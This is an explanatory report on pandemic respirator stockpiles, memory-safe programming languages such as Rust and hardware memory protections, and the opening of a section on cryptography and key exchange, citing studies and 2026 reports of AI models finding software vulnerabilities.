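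Elastomeric respirators have a clearer advantage over N95s in cost and storage. Walker and colleagues cite estimates that a year of pandemic use would cost $30 to $180 per person with an elastomeric and $62.50 to $392.50 with N95s. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that elastomerics need 1.5% of the warehouse space of an equivalent supply of N95s.

### Why the pathogen's design matters less

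Vaccines and antibiotics work against particular microbes, so a government that stocks them has to guess which microbes it will face. An attacker can also alter even a familiar microbe until the drugs fail. Soviet weapons scientists engineered plague to resist more than 15 antibiotics and tried to combine smallpox with Ebola. AI could make such changes easier.

A respirator does not require that guess. Any pathogen must enter the body to do harm, and breathing is the hardest route to close. People can treat water, cook food and cover their skin, but they cannot go without air for more than a few minutes, and their lungs expose a very large surface to it. Rich countries have largely ended waterborne epidemics but still have respiratory pandemics, which fits this argument.

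The argument is sound for the filter itself, because fibres catch a particle based on its size, mass and charge. Rewriting a virus's genes would hardly change how a droplet containing it moves through the air.

However, how much protection people need depends on the pathogen. A mask divides the inhaled dose by its protection factor. If a new pathogen infects people at a tenth of the usual dose, or if patients breathe out ten times as much of it, a mask needs ten times the protection factor to keep the risk the same. A pathogen could also enter through the eyes, which a half-mask doesn't cover. Mulhall and colleagues expect workers to need goggles and protective clothing as well.

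The most relevant analysis of personal protective equipment (PPE) is *Towards a Theory of Pandemic-Proof PPE* (2024), by the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. According to Mulhall and colleagues, it found that N95s would not keep indoor workers safe in a pandemic as transmissible as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. Those workers would need elastomeric or powered respirators, or something better that has not yet been developed.

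Even a mask with a factor of 100 might not be enough over repeated exposures. In the dose model used earlier for far-UVC lamps, suppose that an unmasked worker would inhale five infectious units in a shift beside an infected colleague. With the mask, the worker inhales 0.05 units and has about a 5% chance of infection. After three months, or about 65 such shifts, the total is 3.25 units and the chance of infection is 96%.

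### When both people wear masks

The risk drops much further if the infected colleague wears a respirator too. If each mask lets through 1% of the particles that reach it, the two together cut the worker's exposure by a factor of 10,000. The worker's chance of infection over the same 65 shifts would then be about 3%. Supporters of stockpiling suggest that a 10,000-fold reduction might stop person-to-person spread through the air even for the worst possible pathogen, because people can breathe out only a limited amount of fluid as droplets.

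Many respirators do not filter exhaled air, including older elastomerics, which release it through an open valve, and most powered respirators. With either type, the combined protection factor would be close to the factor for the wearer alone. The Federation of American Scientists points to newer elastomerics that filter in both directions, so a buyer counting on a combined factor of 10,000 has to specify that kind. Even these may leak more outwards than inwards, because breathing out pushes the mask away from the face.

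The fit of each mask affects the result. The table shows an eight-hour shift with steady exposure. If people take their masks off for part of the shift, the overall protection factor is one divided by the average share of particles that gets through over the whole shift.

| What happens during the shift | Overall factor |
|---|---|
| Both masks have factor 100 and stay on | 10,000 |
| One mask fits badly and has factor 10 | 1,000 |
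| Both masks have factor 10 | 100 |
| Both have factor 100, but one person takes theirs off for 30 minutes | About 1,400 |
| Both have factor 100, but both people take them off for the same 5 minutes | About 95 |
| Both have factor 100, but both people take them off for the same 30 minutes | About 16 |
| Both have factor 10, and both people take them off for the same 30 minutes | About 14 |

Workers lose more protection by eating lunch together than by wearing masks that fit badly. Once two people eat together for half an hour, it hardly matters whether their masks have a protection factor of 10 or 100. Employers could avoid most of this loss by staggering meals and providing somewhere with clean air to eat. Mulhall and colleagues also recommend housing some key workers on site, because wearing a mask at work does not prevent infection at home.

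A few badly fitting masks also affect the average disproportionately. If nine masks in ten have a factor of 100 and the tenth has a factor of 5, the average combined factor across randomly paired workers is about 1,200. That is still good protection, but most of the remaining exposure comes from the leaky masks, and their wearers may not know the masks leak.

The second mask does not help if the pathogen comes from the surroundings. Biologists have warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which might persist in soil and dust. Outdoor workers would then be protected only by their own respirators, and advocates of stockpiling are unsure whether a protection factor of 100 would be enough. Some elastomeric respirators regularly exceed 300 or even 1,000, and some military gas masks exceed 10,000, but they may cost more. Everyone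 would also need protected indoor spaces for eating and sleeping.

### How many, and at what price

Estimates of how many Americans would have to keep working outside the home range from 12 to 45 million. Mulhall and colleagues' low and high cases explain much of this spread. The low case, 14 million, assumes that restaurants and shops close, food is delivered to people's homes and only a fifth of healthcare workers work in person. The high case, about 45 million, includes everyone in healthcare and farming and more than a third of workers in industry and services.

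Advocates want to buy 30 million elastomeric respirators for the United States for under $500 million. That is less than $17 each, but the usual price is $20 to $40, which would bring the total to between $600 million and $1.2 billion. A very large order might lower the price. Some overseas manufacturers say they can make elastomerics for under $5, though a government would want to check how well those seal. Even at the usual price, the stockpile would cost far less than a severe pandemic.

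According to Walker and colleagues, Gryphon Scientific recommended a larger stockpile, with enough equipment to protect essential workers for 150 days. It estimated that this would take 58 million elastomeric respirators, allowing for loss and damage. It also recommended that one in ten respirators be powered, for people who cannot wear elastomeric ones. In a stockpile of 30 million, three million powered respirators at a mid-range price of $1,500 each would cost $4.5 billion, several times as much as the other 27 million together.

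The United States has so far relied mainly on disposable respirators. In 2022 its Strategic National Stockpile held about 540 million N95s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If 50 million essential workers each used one a day, the stock would last just under 11 days. If there were 12 million workers, the lowest estimate, it would last 45 days. Workers could wear each N95 for longer, as many did in 2020, but the Federation warns that reused N95s often leak.

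The country has far fewer elastomerics. The national stockpile bought 375,000 in 2021 and gave out 96,000 to learn how a larger programme might work. Mulhall and colleagues added military masks, powered respirators and hospital reserves, and estimated that American stockpiles hold 1.5 million suitable respirators (90% interval 0.86 to 2.7 million). They put the need at 33 million for the first three months (16 to 65 million). Including respirators in shops, warehouses and private workplaces raises the supply to 7.1 million, most of them elastomerics that companies already own for protection against dust and fumes. These estimates are rough; for hospitals, they extrapolated from a survey in which half the respondents did not know or did not answer. But the shortfall is so large that better data would be unlikely to show that supply meets the need.

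In the same model, keeping respirator factories running, along with the deliveries, power and communications they need, would take only about 270,000 respirators. National stockpiles hold an estimated 440,000, so the country could probably protect the people needed to make more, provided that officials supply them first.

### Who is meant to hold the stock

The 2022 count of N95s is old, and the number still within their shelf life is probably lower. Federal policy has also moved away from holding ordinary supplies centrally. After an executive order in March 2025, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which runs the national stockpile, started a programme to help states, tribes and localities build their own reserves, described in its *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program*. In September 2026, ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* described local stockpiles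 as the "first-line source" of anything available commercially. It described the national stockpile as mainly a source of specialised medicines and a backup when local supplies run out, and it announced no purchase of respirators.

ASPR acknowledges that the local stockpiles have no dedicated federal funding. Some states will pay for them anyway, and ASPR names North Dakota as a success. But many states had already begun throwing out the masks they bought in 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Walker and colleagues report a similar problem at the national level, where protective equipment depended on emergency money that has run out. They proposed a first purchase of 200,000 reusable respirators for about $10 million. That would be enough for many frontline hospital workers, but it is less than 1% of what Mulhall and colleagues estimate the country would need.

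### Getting a mask onto a face

Advocates aim to get elastomeric respirators to most critical workers within 24 hours. Nothing in past pandemics suggests that a central warehouse could do that.

The United States had a stockpile in the 2009 influenza pandemic, with 104 million N95s bought in 2006. During the pandemic, officials sent three-quarters of the stockpile's N95s to state health departments, which had to pass them on to hospitals. Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues report in *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain* that commercial orders meanwhile ran two to three years ahead of supply, and that some hospitals ordered the same masks from several suppliers in the hope that one would deliver. Manufacturers could not tell how much of the demand was real. Some of the stockpiled respirators were also models that hospital staff had never trained with or passed a fit test on.

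One federal programme accelerated the delivery of 1.2 billion protective items during COVID-19, according to CIDRAP's *US program sped delivery of 1.2 billion personal protective equipment items*, but masks would already have to be close to workers to meet a 24-hour target. The Federation of American Scientists wants employers to keep one reusable respirator on site for each critical worker, each taking up about as much room as a large coffee mug. It puts the cost at around $3 per worker a year, which is plausible for a $30 mask that lasts ten years but leaves little for new filters.

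Training and fit testing would add to the cost. Employers who hand out elastomerics normally have to run a full respiratory protection programme, including medical evaluations. The Federation wants OSHA to announce in advance when it would relax those rules. That would get masks to workers faster, but fit tests are how people discover leaks, so without them a protection factor of 10 would be more likely and a factor of 100 less likely. The Latecomer's *Essential Workers Need Essential Protection* argues for powered respirators because seals are hard to maintain at work and nobody could organise fit tests for every essential worker during a pandemic. These difficulties are real, but at $1,500 each, powered respirators for 30 million people would cost $45 billion. Fit-testing workers before a pandemic and having them practise once a year would be much cheaper.

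Hospitals that already use elastomerics offer some evidence on whether people would wear them. Walker and colleagues cite a 2016 survey of 1,152 healthcare workers, which found a preference for elastomerics over N95s when the risk was high, and conclude that acceptance is not a barrier in healthcare. In a larger survey in 2021, about half preferred an elastomeric or powered respirator to an N95, and the most common complaint about elastomerics was difficulty communicating.

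People don't always wear the respirator they prefer. For *Storage and Availability of Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care*, Hines, Brown and colleagues surveyed staff in a medical system that had used elastomerics since 2009. Of 432 people assigned one, 35% usually wore something else. Of those who had switched, 41% said the right elastomeric was always available when they needed it, compared with 77% of those who still used theirs. A quarter of those who had switched kept theirs in the car or at home, or didn't know where it was. Only about a fifth of eligible staff answered, and people who had already switched had less reason to keep the mask nearby. Still, the survey suggests that a respirator kept in the wrong place may go unused, even by trained hospital staff.

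About three-quarters of the respondents had never changed their filters, but particle filters usually need changing only when they expire, become dirty or damaged, or make breathing harder. Cleaning could be more of a burden. Participants in a workshop on bird flu heard that cleaning reusable equipment can be slow and expensive, according to the National Academies' *Personal Protective Equipment for Influenza A(H5N1) in High-Risk Farm Settings* (2026).

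If infection usually meant death, people would have a stronger reason to wear a mask, but they might also refuse to go to work. Mulhall and colleagues note that Liberia's rice yields fell by 12% during the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak, largely because people feared infection. A respirator would keep such workers at their jobs only if they trusted it, which is another reason to let them try it before they need it. People also have to know when they need protection, so even a full stockpile would not help against a pathogen that spreads unnoticed.

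### Years on a shelf

Respirator filters hold up well in storage. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) tested 3,971 respirators made between 2003 and 2013 from ten stockpile facilities, and 98% still met the standards for filtering and ease of breathing (*Inhalation and Exhalation Resistance and Filtration Performance of Stockpiled Air-Purifying Respirators*, 2020). All 430 N95s that NIOSH tested from one federal site passed at 12 to 13 years old, well past the typical five-year shelf life.

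Those tests did not measure how well the masks sealed, which usually matters more than the filter. The elastic straps that hold an N95 against the face can weaken with age. According to the CDC, NIOSH tested the fit of 293 N95s stored for 9 to 13 years and found differences from newer ones that varied by product and manufacturing lot. AIHA's *NIOSH Tests Effects of Stockpiling Respirators on Fit, Strap Elasticity* (2021) describes some of the differences as substantial. So expired N95s are worth keeping for an emergency, but a manager should check the fit of a sample from each lot before relying on that lot.

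*Developing a methodology to collect empirical data that informs policy and practices* (Greenawald, Moore and colleagues, 2021) reports inventories covering about 53 million respirators in 20 American stockpiles. Fewer than 1% were elastomeric. Among the stockpiles that reported ages, 69% of the respirators had been stored for 5 to 10 years and another 26% for longer. Storage conditions vary a great deal. None of the ten sites the researchers visited controlled humidity beyond what the building provided. One had kept its respirators in an outdoor trailer, and the boxes appeared mouldy.

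The same neglect seems to follow each emergency. A 3M executive told a National Academies workshop that when COVID-19 arrived, the national stockpile had products past their shelf life and many employers had no stockpile at all. *Poor oversight and vague outlines* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Canada's auditor general found that the country's public health agency had not managed its emergency stockpiles effectively. It links to a newspaper report that the reserve was overflowing with expired equipment from the pandemic. *Auditor General Finds Costly Failures in Canadian Emergency Medical Stockpile* (NetNewsLedger, 2026) reports that the government accepted the audit's recommendations and pointed to recent progress.

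The usual remedy is rotation, in which hospitals use the oldest masks and the stockpile buys new ones to replace them. BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes a campaign to get one country to build and rotate a stockpile for a six-month worst case. Rotation looks feasible for N95s, because replacing 540 million every five years means rotating 108 million a year, about 7% of the 1.5 billion that Patel and colleagues give as routine annual US production.

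Elastomerics are harder to rotate because few people buy them. Replacing 30 million every ten years would mean finding users for three million a year. Mulhall and colleagues' assumptions about sales and prices imply that Americans buy between 1.7 and 6.7 million in a normal year, so the three million from the stockpile could equal nearly half of those purchases or exceed them. Unless hospitals and other employers start using many more elastomerics, the government would have to throw most of the old ones away and replace them every decade.

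## Memory-safe programming languages

Many of the most damaging computer break-ins start when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Memory-safe languages prevent nearly all such errors, however skilled the attacker. Google's figures from its Android operating system suggest a very large benefit in new code. They give less reason for confidence about old code, where AI models have recently found flaws that people missed for decades.

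### Overflows and freed memory

A program keeps its data in a long row of numbered bytes. Suppose a C program sets aside eight bytes for a username, and the next byte records whether the user is an administrator. If the program copies in a nine-character name without checking the length, the ninth character overwrites the administrator byte. This error is called a buffer overflow. Attackers often use it to overwrite something more useful, such as a stored address that determines which instruction runs next.

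The other common error, use-after-free, occurs when a program uses memory it has already given back. For example, a program deletes a customer's record and frees the memory, but another part of the program still holds the record's address. The system then reuses the space for a message from a stranger. When the program next looks up the record, it reads the stranger's text as account details.

C and its descendant C++ leave it to programmers to avoid both errors. Programmers usually do, but an operating system can have tens of millions of lines of code, and an attacker may need only one mistake. Google reports that memory-safety flaws tend to be more severe than other kinds, easier to reach remotely and more likely to be used in real attacks.

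Memory-safety bugs also suit AI models particularly well. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on them partly because they are easy to verify. A standard testing tool checks every memory access and reports the illegal ones, so a model can try an idea, see whether it worked and try again without human help. All 112 reports from an earlier model that the researchers sent to Firefox's developers were genuine. Models also find logic flaws, but those are rarely as easy to confirm.

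### How Rust prevents them

Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, is the main memory-safe alternative to C and C++ for operating systems. Each value in a Rust program has one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program automatically frees the value's memory. A programmer can transfer the value to a new owner, but the compiler then rejects any further use of the old owner.

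Other parts of the program can borrow a value by taking a reference to it. The compiler checks that no reference outlasts the value it refers to, so it rejects this program:

```rust
let name = String::from("Ada");
let greeting = &name;      // greeting borrows name
drop(name);                // error: name is still borrowed
println!("{greeting}");
```

In C, the equivalent program would compile, and the last line would read freed memory.

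Rust also allows a value to have either many references that can only read it or a single reference that can change it, but never both at once. This prevents a common bug. When a list outgrows its space, the program may move it somewhere larger and free the old space. If another part of the program were still reading an item in the list, its reference would point to freed memory. Under Rust's rule, no code can lengthen the list while other code holds a reference into it.

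The compiler can't always detect an overflow in advance, because the length of a username, for example, may depend on what somebody types. Rust therefore relies on the bounds checks described earlier while the program runs, except where the compiler can prove that a check is unnecessary. If the program tries to read the ninth item in a list of eight, it normally stops. An attacker may still be able to crash the program this way, which matters a good deal for a hospital server or a power station, but can't use the overflow to take control.

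Java, Python and Go also check bounds, but they handle freed memory with a garbage collector, a component that periodically works out which data the program can still reach and frees the rest. Because the collector never frees data the program can still reach, ordinary code cannot have a use-after-free error. Garbage collection takes extra memory and processing time, and sometimes pauses the program at awkward moments. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) states that Rust's compile-time rules offer comparable security without that overhead. This is why Rust can replace C in places where Java cannot.

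### Why some code has to be unsafe

A driver controls a device by writing to particular memory addresses. On one machine, writing to a certain address might switch on the network card. The Rust compiler has no information about which addresses control devices, so it cannot distinguish these writes from writes to unallocated memory. Operating systems also have to call older C code, which the compiler cannot check.

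Rust lets programmers do these things inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where they are responsible for upholding some of the rules themselves. Most of the compiler's checks still apply there. Programmers usually wrap an unsafe block in an ordinary function, designed so that no safe code calling it can cause a memory error. A mistake in that function can cause a memory error to appear in code that looks safe.

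*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4% of Android's Rust code is inside unsafe blocks. Android has roughly five million lines of Rust, so reviewers still have to examine about 200,000 lines closely. If the same code were in C++, they would have to examine all five million that way.

### What happened on Android

Google's Android team started moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025.

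The memory-safety share can fall because other flaws become more common, so the absolute numbers matter too. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety flaws for 2019. Google counted 27 in the first nine months of 2024 and projected 36 for the full year, 84% below the 2019 figure. Together, the counts and percentages suggest that other flaws rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024. Had they stayed at 70, the memory-safety share in 2024 would have been about 34% instead of 24%, so the fall in share slightly overstates the improvement.

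Google does not appear to have published a share for 2026, and its monthly updates show only how many flaws it is fixing. Arghire's *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports more fixes in one month than the roughly 150 vulnerabilities implied for all of 2024, though the two counts may not cover the same components. December's update fixed 85 more, including two that could let an attacker run code on a phone without its owner doing anything, according to The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026). One is in a decoder for MPEG-2, a 1990s video format, and the other is in software that carriers use for voice calls. Both involve memory corruption, according to RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026), so memory-safety flaws still occur on Android, though less often than before.

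Rust also seems to make programmers more productive. Vander Stoep found that Google's developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust changes also took about 25% less time to review and needed about 20% fewer revisions. Many of the same engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer. But nobody assigned the work at random, and Rust code is mostly new, whereas a C++ change often means altering old, complicated code. This probably explains some of the difference, but even if it explained all of it, the figures would provide no evidence that safer code slows a team down, which is the usual objection to security measures.

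### How much rests on one bug

Vander Stoep's most striking figure is a thousandfold reduction in the density of memory-safety flaws. The calculation is short. Android had about five million lines of Rust and one known memory-safety flaw in them, which gives

1 flaw / 5 million lines = 0.2 per million lines.

Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines, so the ratio is about 5,000. Vander Stoep rounds this down to "more than 1000x".

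The single flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads images. Counting it was cautious, because Google fixed it before any public release and it could not have been exploited. Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, had put blocked-off regions around large pieces of data, so the overflow caused a crash.

A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain. If flaws occur at random, finding one is compatible with an expected number from about 0.03 to 5.6 (95% confidence interval), or 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. But even the top of that range is about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++. Android's Rust would have to contain 500 memory-safety flaws for the gap to be only tenfold.

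A bigger problem is that the figure counts only flaws that someone has found. Android's C and C++ code has been under attack for many years, while most of its Rust code dates from 2023 or later. Google's estimates of how long flaws usually stay hidden imply that people would have found only a third to a half of the flaws in 18-month-old code. Correcting for this would double or triple the Rust figure, but the gap would still be well over a thousandfold.

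Kobzol (2026) warns in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* that published vulnerability counts for the two languages are not comparable, because the standard for Rust libraries is stricter. Rust developers treat a library as faulty if any safe program could cause a memory error by calling it, even if no real program does. Almost any C library would fail that test, but C developers would blame the program that misused the library.

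Another check is to assume that the 4% of Android's Rust code that is unsafe is as prone to flaws as C. Those 200,000 lines would then contain about 200 flaws, or 40 per million lines of Rust overall, which is still 25 times better than C and C++. Vander Stoep thinks this assumption is much too pessimistic, because reviewers look harder at unsafe blocks and programmers keep them small. The true improvement is probably between 25-fold and several thousandfold, and even 25-fold would justify writing new code in Rust.

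### Why Google started with new code

Android still contains far more C and C++ than anyone could quickly rewrite. Google argues that most of it can stay, at least for now, because old code has already had most of its flaws found. If the average flaw lasts λ years before someone finds and fixes it, and flaws disappear at a steady rate, then the share left after *t* years is

exp(−*t*/λ).

In Android and the Chromium browser, the average lifetime of a flaw (λ) is about 2.5 years, so half the flaws would be gone after 1.7 years, and new code should have 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. A wider study of open-source software, by Alexopoulos and others, found longer lifetimes. Its results imply a λ of about 4.1 years, a half-life of 2.8 years and a 3.4-fold difference between new and five-year-old code.

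Most flaws are therefore in recent code, so a company that writes its new code in a safe language removes the main source of new ones. Google simulated a program that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to switch languages. In the simulation, memory-safety flaws fell sharply even though the total amount of unsafe code kept growing, because the unsafe code was getting older.

Android's yearly reports fell more than the theory predicts. With a λ of 2.5 years, they would have fallen to about 14% of their 2019 level by 2024 if developers had stopped writing C and C++ altogether in 2019. They fell to 16% even though developers were still adding large amounts of C++, so something besides the switch must have helped. Google suggests that its parallel work on making the old code safer contributed, and chance may have too, since the counts vary from year to year.

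### Flaws that survived for decades

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview is a hard test for this argument. The flaws it found include three that had been in well-known programs for 16, 17 and 27 years, all in code that handles data from untrusted sources.

| Where the flaw was | Age | What an attacker could do | Likely result in safe Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg, which decodes video for many services | 16 years | Write a few bytes out of bounds, which would be hard to exploit | The decoder stops |
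| File-sharing server in the FreeBSD operating system | 17 years | Take full control over the internet | The server stops |
| Network code in the OpenBSD operating system | 27 years | Crash the machine remotely | The compiler makes the programmer deal with the missing item, but a careless fix could still crash |

The last column is a judgement about what each mistake would have led to under Rust's rules. Rust would have made the most difference in FreeBSD, where the program checked the length of incoming data against a limit larger than the space available. Two common protections were missing. The compiler setting that detects this kind of overwriting did not cover that piece of memory, and FreeBSD does not randomise the location of its kernel. Protections that developers add to C one by one can leave gaps like these, whereas Rust's bounds checks apply unless a programmer deliberately avoids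 them.

By Google's formula, a flaw has between a 1 in 600 and a 1 in 50 chance of lasting 16 years, and between a 1 in 49,000 and a 1 in 740 chance of lasting 27. A few flaws that old do not refute the theory, because these programs are huge and may have started with many flaws. Carlini and colleagues write that many of the flaws the model found were ten or twenty years old, but they don't break them down by age. A proper test would compare how many flaws a model finds per line in old and new code.

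Still, the FFmpeg flaw shows a weakness in the formula. Researchers can measure the lifetimes only of flaws that someone has found with the tools available at the time. FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, and fuzzers had fed its decoders enormous numbers of random files. They missed this flaw because triggering it takes a video frame divided into 65,536 pieces, and real videos use only a handful. Another five years of the same testing would have done very little to find such a flaw. Old code may still contain many difficult flaws after the easy ones have been found, and a model that reads and reasons about code can find some of them.

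The model can also do this cheaply. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, and several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. Anyone with a comparable model could now search code that attackers used to ignore because they assumed somebody had already checked it.

The models have also kept improving. Mythos Preview failed to exploit the Linux kernel from another machine in April 2026. By October, an unreleased Anthropic model had found a way to run code remotely on Linux without any action by the user, according to Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026).

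Google's advice to begin with new code remains sound, since adding C++ to a program gives the models more flaws to find. But age is no longer a good reason to leave old code alone. Components that read files or messages from strangers are better candidates for early replacement, whatever their age. Google has already replaced some of these in Chromium, where Rust now handles PNG images, web fonts and JSON data. For the rest, owners can use AI to translate C into Rust or to find flaws before attackers do, although maintainers are already behind with repairs.

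### Flaws in memory-safe code

The flaw that Mythos Preview found in unsafe code was in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. A virtual machine monitor lets a cloud company run several customers' systems on one computer while keeping them apart. Carlini and colleagues consider unsafe operations unavoidable in software that works so closely with hardware. The flaw let a hostile customer write outside the permitted memory and into the monitor's own.

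Crashing the host computer would have been easy, but the model failed to turn the flaw into a working takeover. That is mildly encouraging, though one failed attempt can't show that a takeover was impossible. Carlini and colleagues did not name the program. On the same day, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) announced an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor written in Rust, and warned that it could crash the monitor and might let an attacker run code on the host. The Firecracker flaw might be the one the model found.

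Unsafe code in a shared library can affect many programs at once. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes how a Microsoft team used an AI-powered scanner to find several memory-safety bugs in the library that comes with Rust. Some of them could cause errors in programs written entirely in safe code. In each case, the underlying unsafe code relied on something that wasn't guaranteed, such as a user's own code behaving correctly. People were finding such bugs before AI models could. Georgia Tech describes an earlier project in which Bae and colleagues ran a conventional scanner over 43,000 Rust packages and found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs.

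The compiler can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes tests of ways to use language models to find places where software breaks its own rules. One method was to ask Claude to prove that a program is correct and to treat each step it could not prove as a possible bug. For Rust, this produced a five-line program that contains no unsafe code but reads freed memory. According to Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026), the compiler had accepted such programs since April 2019, and the bug was still open in early December 2026, along with about 178 similar ones. In October, someone else reported a compiler bug that had existed for 11 years (Owen, 2026, *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*).

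These bugs are less dangerous than they sound, because an attacker usually sends data to a finished program and cannot control its source code. For an attacker to benefit from a compiler bug, a programmer must have accidentally written the unusual code that triggers it, or the attacker must get malicious code into a package that others use. The Rust project believes that exploiting the 11-year-old hole would require deliberately malicious code.

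The Linux kernel has a checker that inspects small programs before the kernel runs them with high privileges. Anthropic's researchers used the same proof method on it and found more than 100 bugs of this type. A mistake in this checker is more serious than one in the Rust compiler, because the checker exists to vet untrusted code, which attackers can supply themselves.

A memory-safe language therefore concentrates the risk in unsafe blocks, widely used libraries and the compiler. AI models can search those places too, but there is far less code to search, and fixing the compiler or a library protects every program that developers rebuild with the corrected version.

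### Protection built into the processor

Hardware can protect C and C++ programs that nobody will rewrite. Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) builds on memory tagging, a feature of Arm processors. The processor gives each 16-byte piece of memory one of 16 tags and stores a matching tag in the pointer, the address a program uses to reach that memory. If the tags differ when the program uses the pointer, the processor stops the access. Neighbouring blocks can have different tags, so an overflow from one into the next fails. When the program frees a block, the system changes its tag, so old pointers stop working.

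With only 16 tags, a random guess is right about one time in 16. A wrong guess usually crashes the program and may alert its owner, so attackers can't easily keep guessing. Tagging also misses errors inside a single block. In the username example, the name and the administrator byte could easily share a tag, so the processor would not block the ninth character.

Privacy Guides' *First Public Kernel Memory Exploit of on Apple's M5 Chip Found* (2026) quotes Apple's aim of making spyware attacks based on memory corruption "immensely more expensive". Apple did not promise to block them completely. It spent five years on Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), and its own research found that MIE disrupts every publicly known exploit chain against recent versions of iOS.

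In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced the first public exploit of the macOS kernel that works with MIE switched on. One of its researchers found the bugs on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. The exploit combined two flaws and changed data that the kernel relies on, without diverting the kernel from its normal instructions. Mythos Preview found the bugs quickly, because they belonged to familiar types, and helped throughout the exploit's development. Calif says getting past MIE itself required human expertise.

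The attack defeated five years of work in a week, but it starts from an ordinary user account on a Mac. An attacker would first need another way in, and spyware on a phone usually has to arrive from outside. Nobody measured how long the same team would have taken without MIE, so the exploit doesn't show how much the protection slowed them down. It does show that skilled people with a good AI model can overcome a defence that relies on making attacks harder.

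CHERI, developed by researchers at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, comes closer to a hard barrier. It replaces each ordinary pointer with one that carries the limits of the memory it may reach, and the processor blocks any access outside those limits. A hidden marker shows whether a pointer is genuine. Tampering with the pointer removes the marker, so an attacker cannot get past the check by guessing a tag. However, the pointers take up twice as much space as ordinary ones, and stopping use-after-free errors requires extra software to find and cancel old pointers.

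| Protection | Buffer overflow | Use-after-free | What adopting it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Rust | A check stops the program | The compiler rejects the code | Writing or rewriting code in Rust |
| Garbage-collected language | A check stops the program | Memory in use is never freed | Rewriting, with more memory and processing time |
| Memory tagging, including MIE | Stopped if the tags differ | Stopped if the tags differ | New processors and a suitable operating system |
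| CHERI | The processor stops it | Needs additional software | New processors, recompiling and some changes to code |

Hardware can protect old C code without a rewrite, but only on machines with the right processor. People replace their phones every few years, so memory tagging could reach most phones fairly soon. Factories, hospitals and power companies often keep equipment for decades, and much of their old C code will keep running on processors without such protection.

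## Cryptography and the post-quantum transition

Even a program with no memory errors may have to send data across networks that strangers control, and cryptography protects the data there. It keeps a bank login or a medical record secret even if an attacker copies all the traffic, and it lets a phone confirm that a software update came from the manufacturer. This protection depends on unproved assumptions that certain mathematical problems take too much computation to solve, and in 2026 AI models started to overturn beliefs of this kind.

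### Agreeing on a key in public

A key is a string of bits. The most common cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message. With a 128-bit key, it works in ten rounds, each of which mixes the data further.

If a thousand people each wanted to share a separate key with each of the others beforehand, they would need 499,500 keys and would have to deliver every one without anybody intercepting it. Key exchange avoids this by letting two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret, even while an eavesdropper records everything they send.

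The oldest method, Diffie–Hellman, works like this with very small numbers. A browser and a website openly agree to use 5 and 23. The browser secretly picks 7, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 17. The website secretly picks 3, follows the same steps and sends 10. The browser then raises 10 to the power 7, the website raises 17 to the power 3, and both get a remainder of 14 after dividing by 23. They can turn this shared number into an AES key.

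An eavesdropper has 5, 23, 17 and 10, and needs to find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. That is easy here because there are only 22 possibilities. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or points on an elliptic curve, which give the same security with much shorter numbers. A computer can raise a number to a 900-digit power in a few thousand multiplications, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the power from the result. The exchange's security depends on the assumption that no such way exists.

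Digital signatures show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The signer computes a hash of the message and combines it with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Browsers need signatures because key exchange alone does not reveal who is at the other end. A certificate authority signs a certificate that links each website to its public key, so an impostor without the website's private key cannot pose as it. Many signatures use elliptic curves, and others use RSA, which relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number.

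### What more computing power can't do

A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose an attacker has a billion computers that each test a trillion keys a second. Together they test 10^21 keys a second, so trying them all takes

3.4 × 10^38 / 10^21 = 3.4 × 10^17 seconds,

or about 11 billion years. On average the attacker would find the key halfway through, after 5.4 billion years. Computers a thousand times faster would reduce this to 5.4 million years, and the defender could cancel the improvement by adding ten bits to the key. AES also comes with 256-bit keys, which take 14 rounds instead of ten. An AI model that runs in a million copies does not make this search practical.

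The calculation assumes that the attacker has to guess, but in key exchange the public numbers are mathematically related to the secret, and an attacker can exploit that. Suppose the secret power could be anything up to a trillion. The attacker could calculate the results for the first million powers, store them in a table, and then work back from the target in jumps of a million until a result appears in the table. That takes at most about two million steps instead of a trillion, on the same computer.

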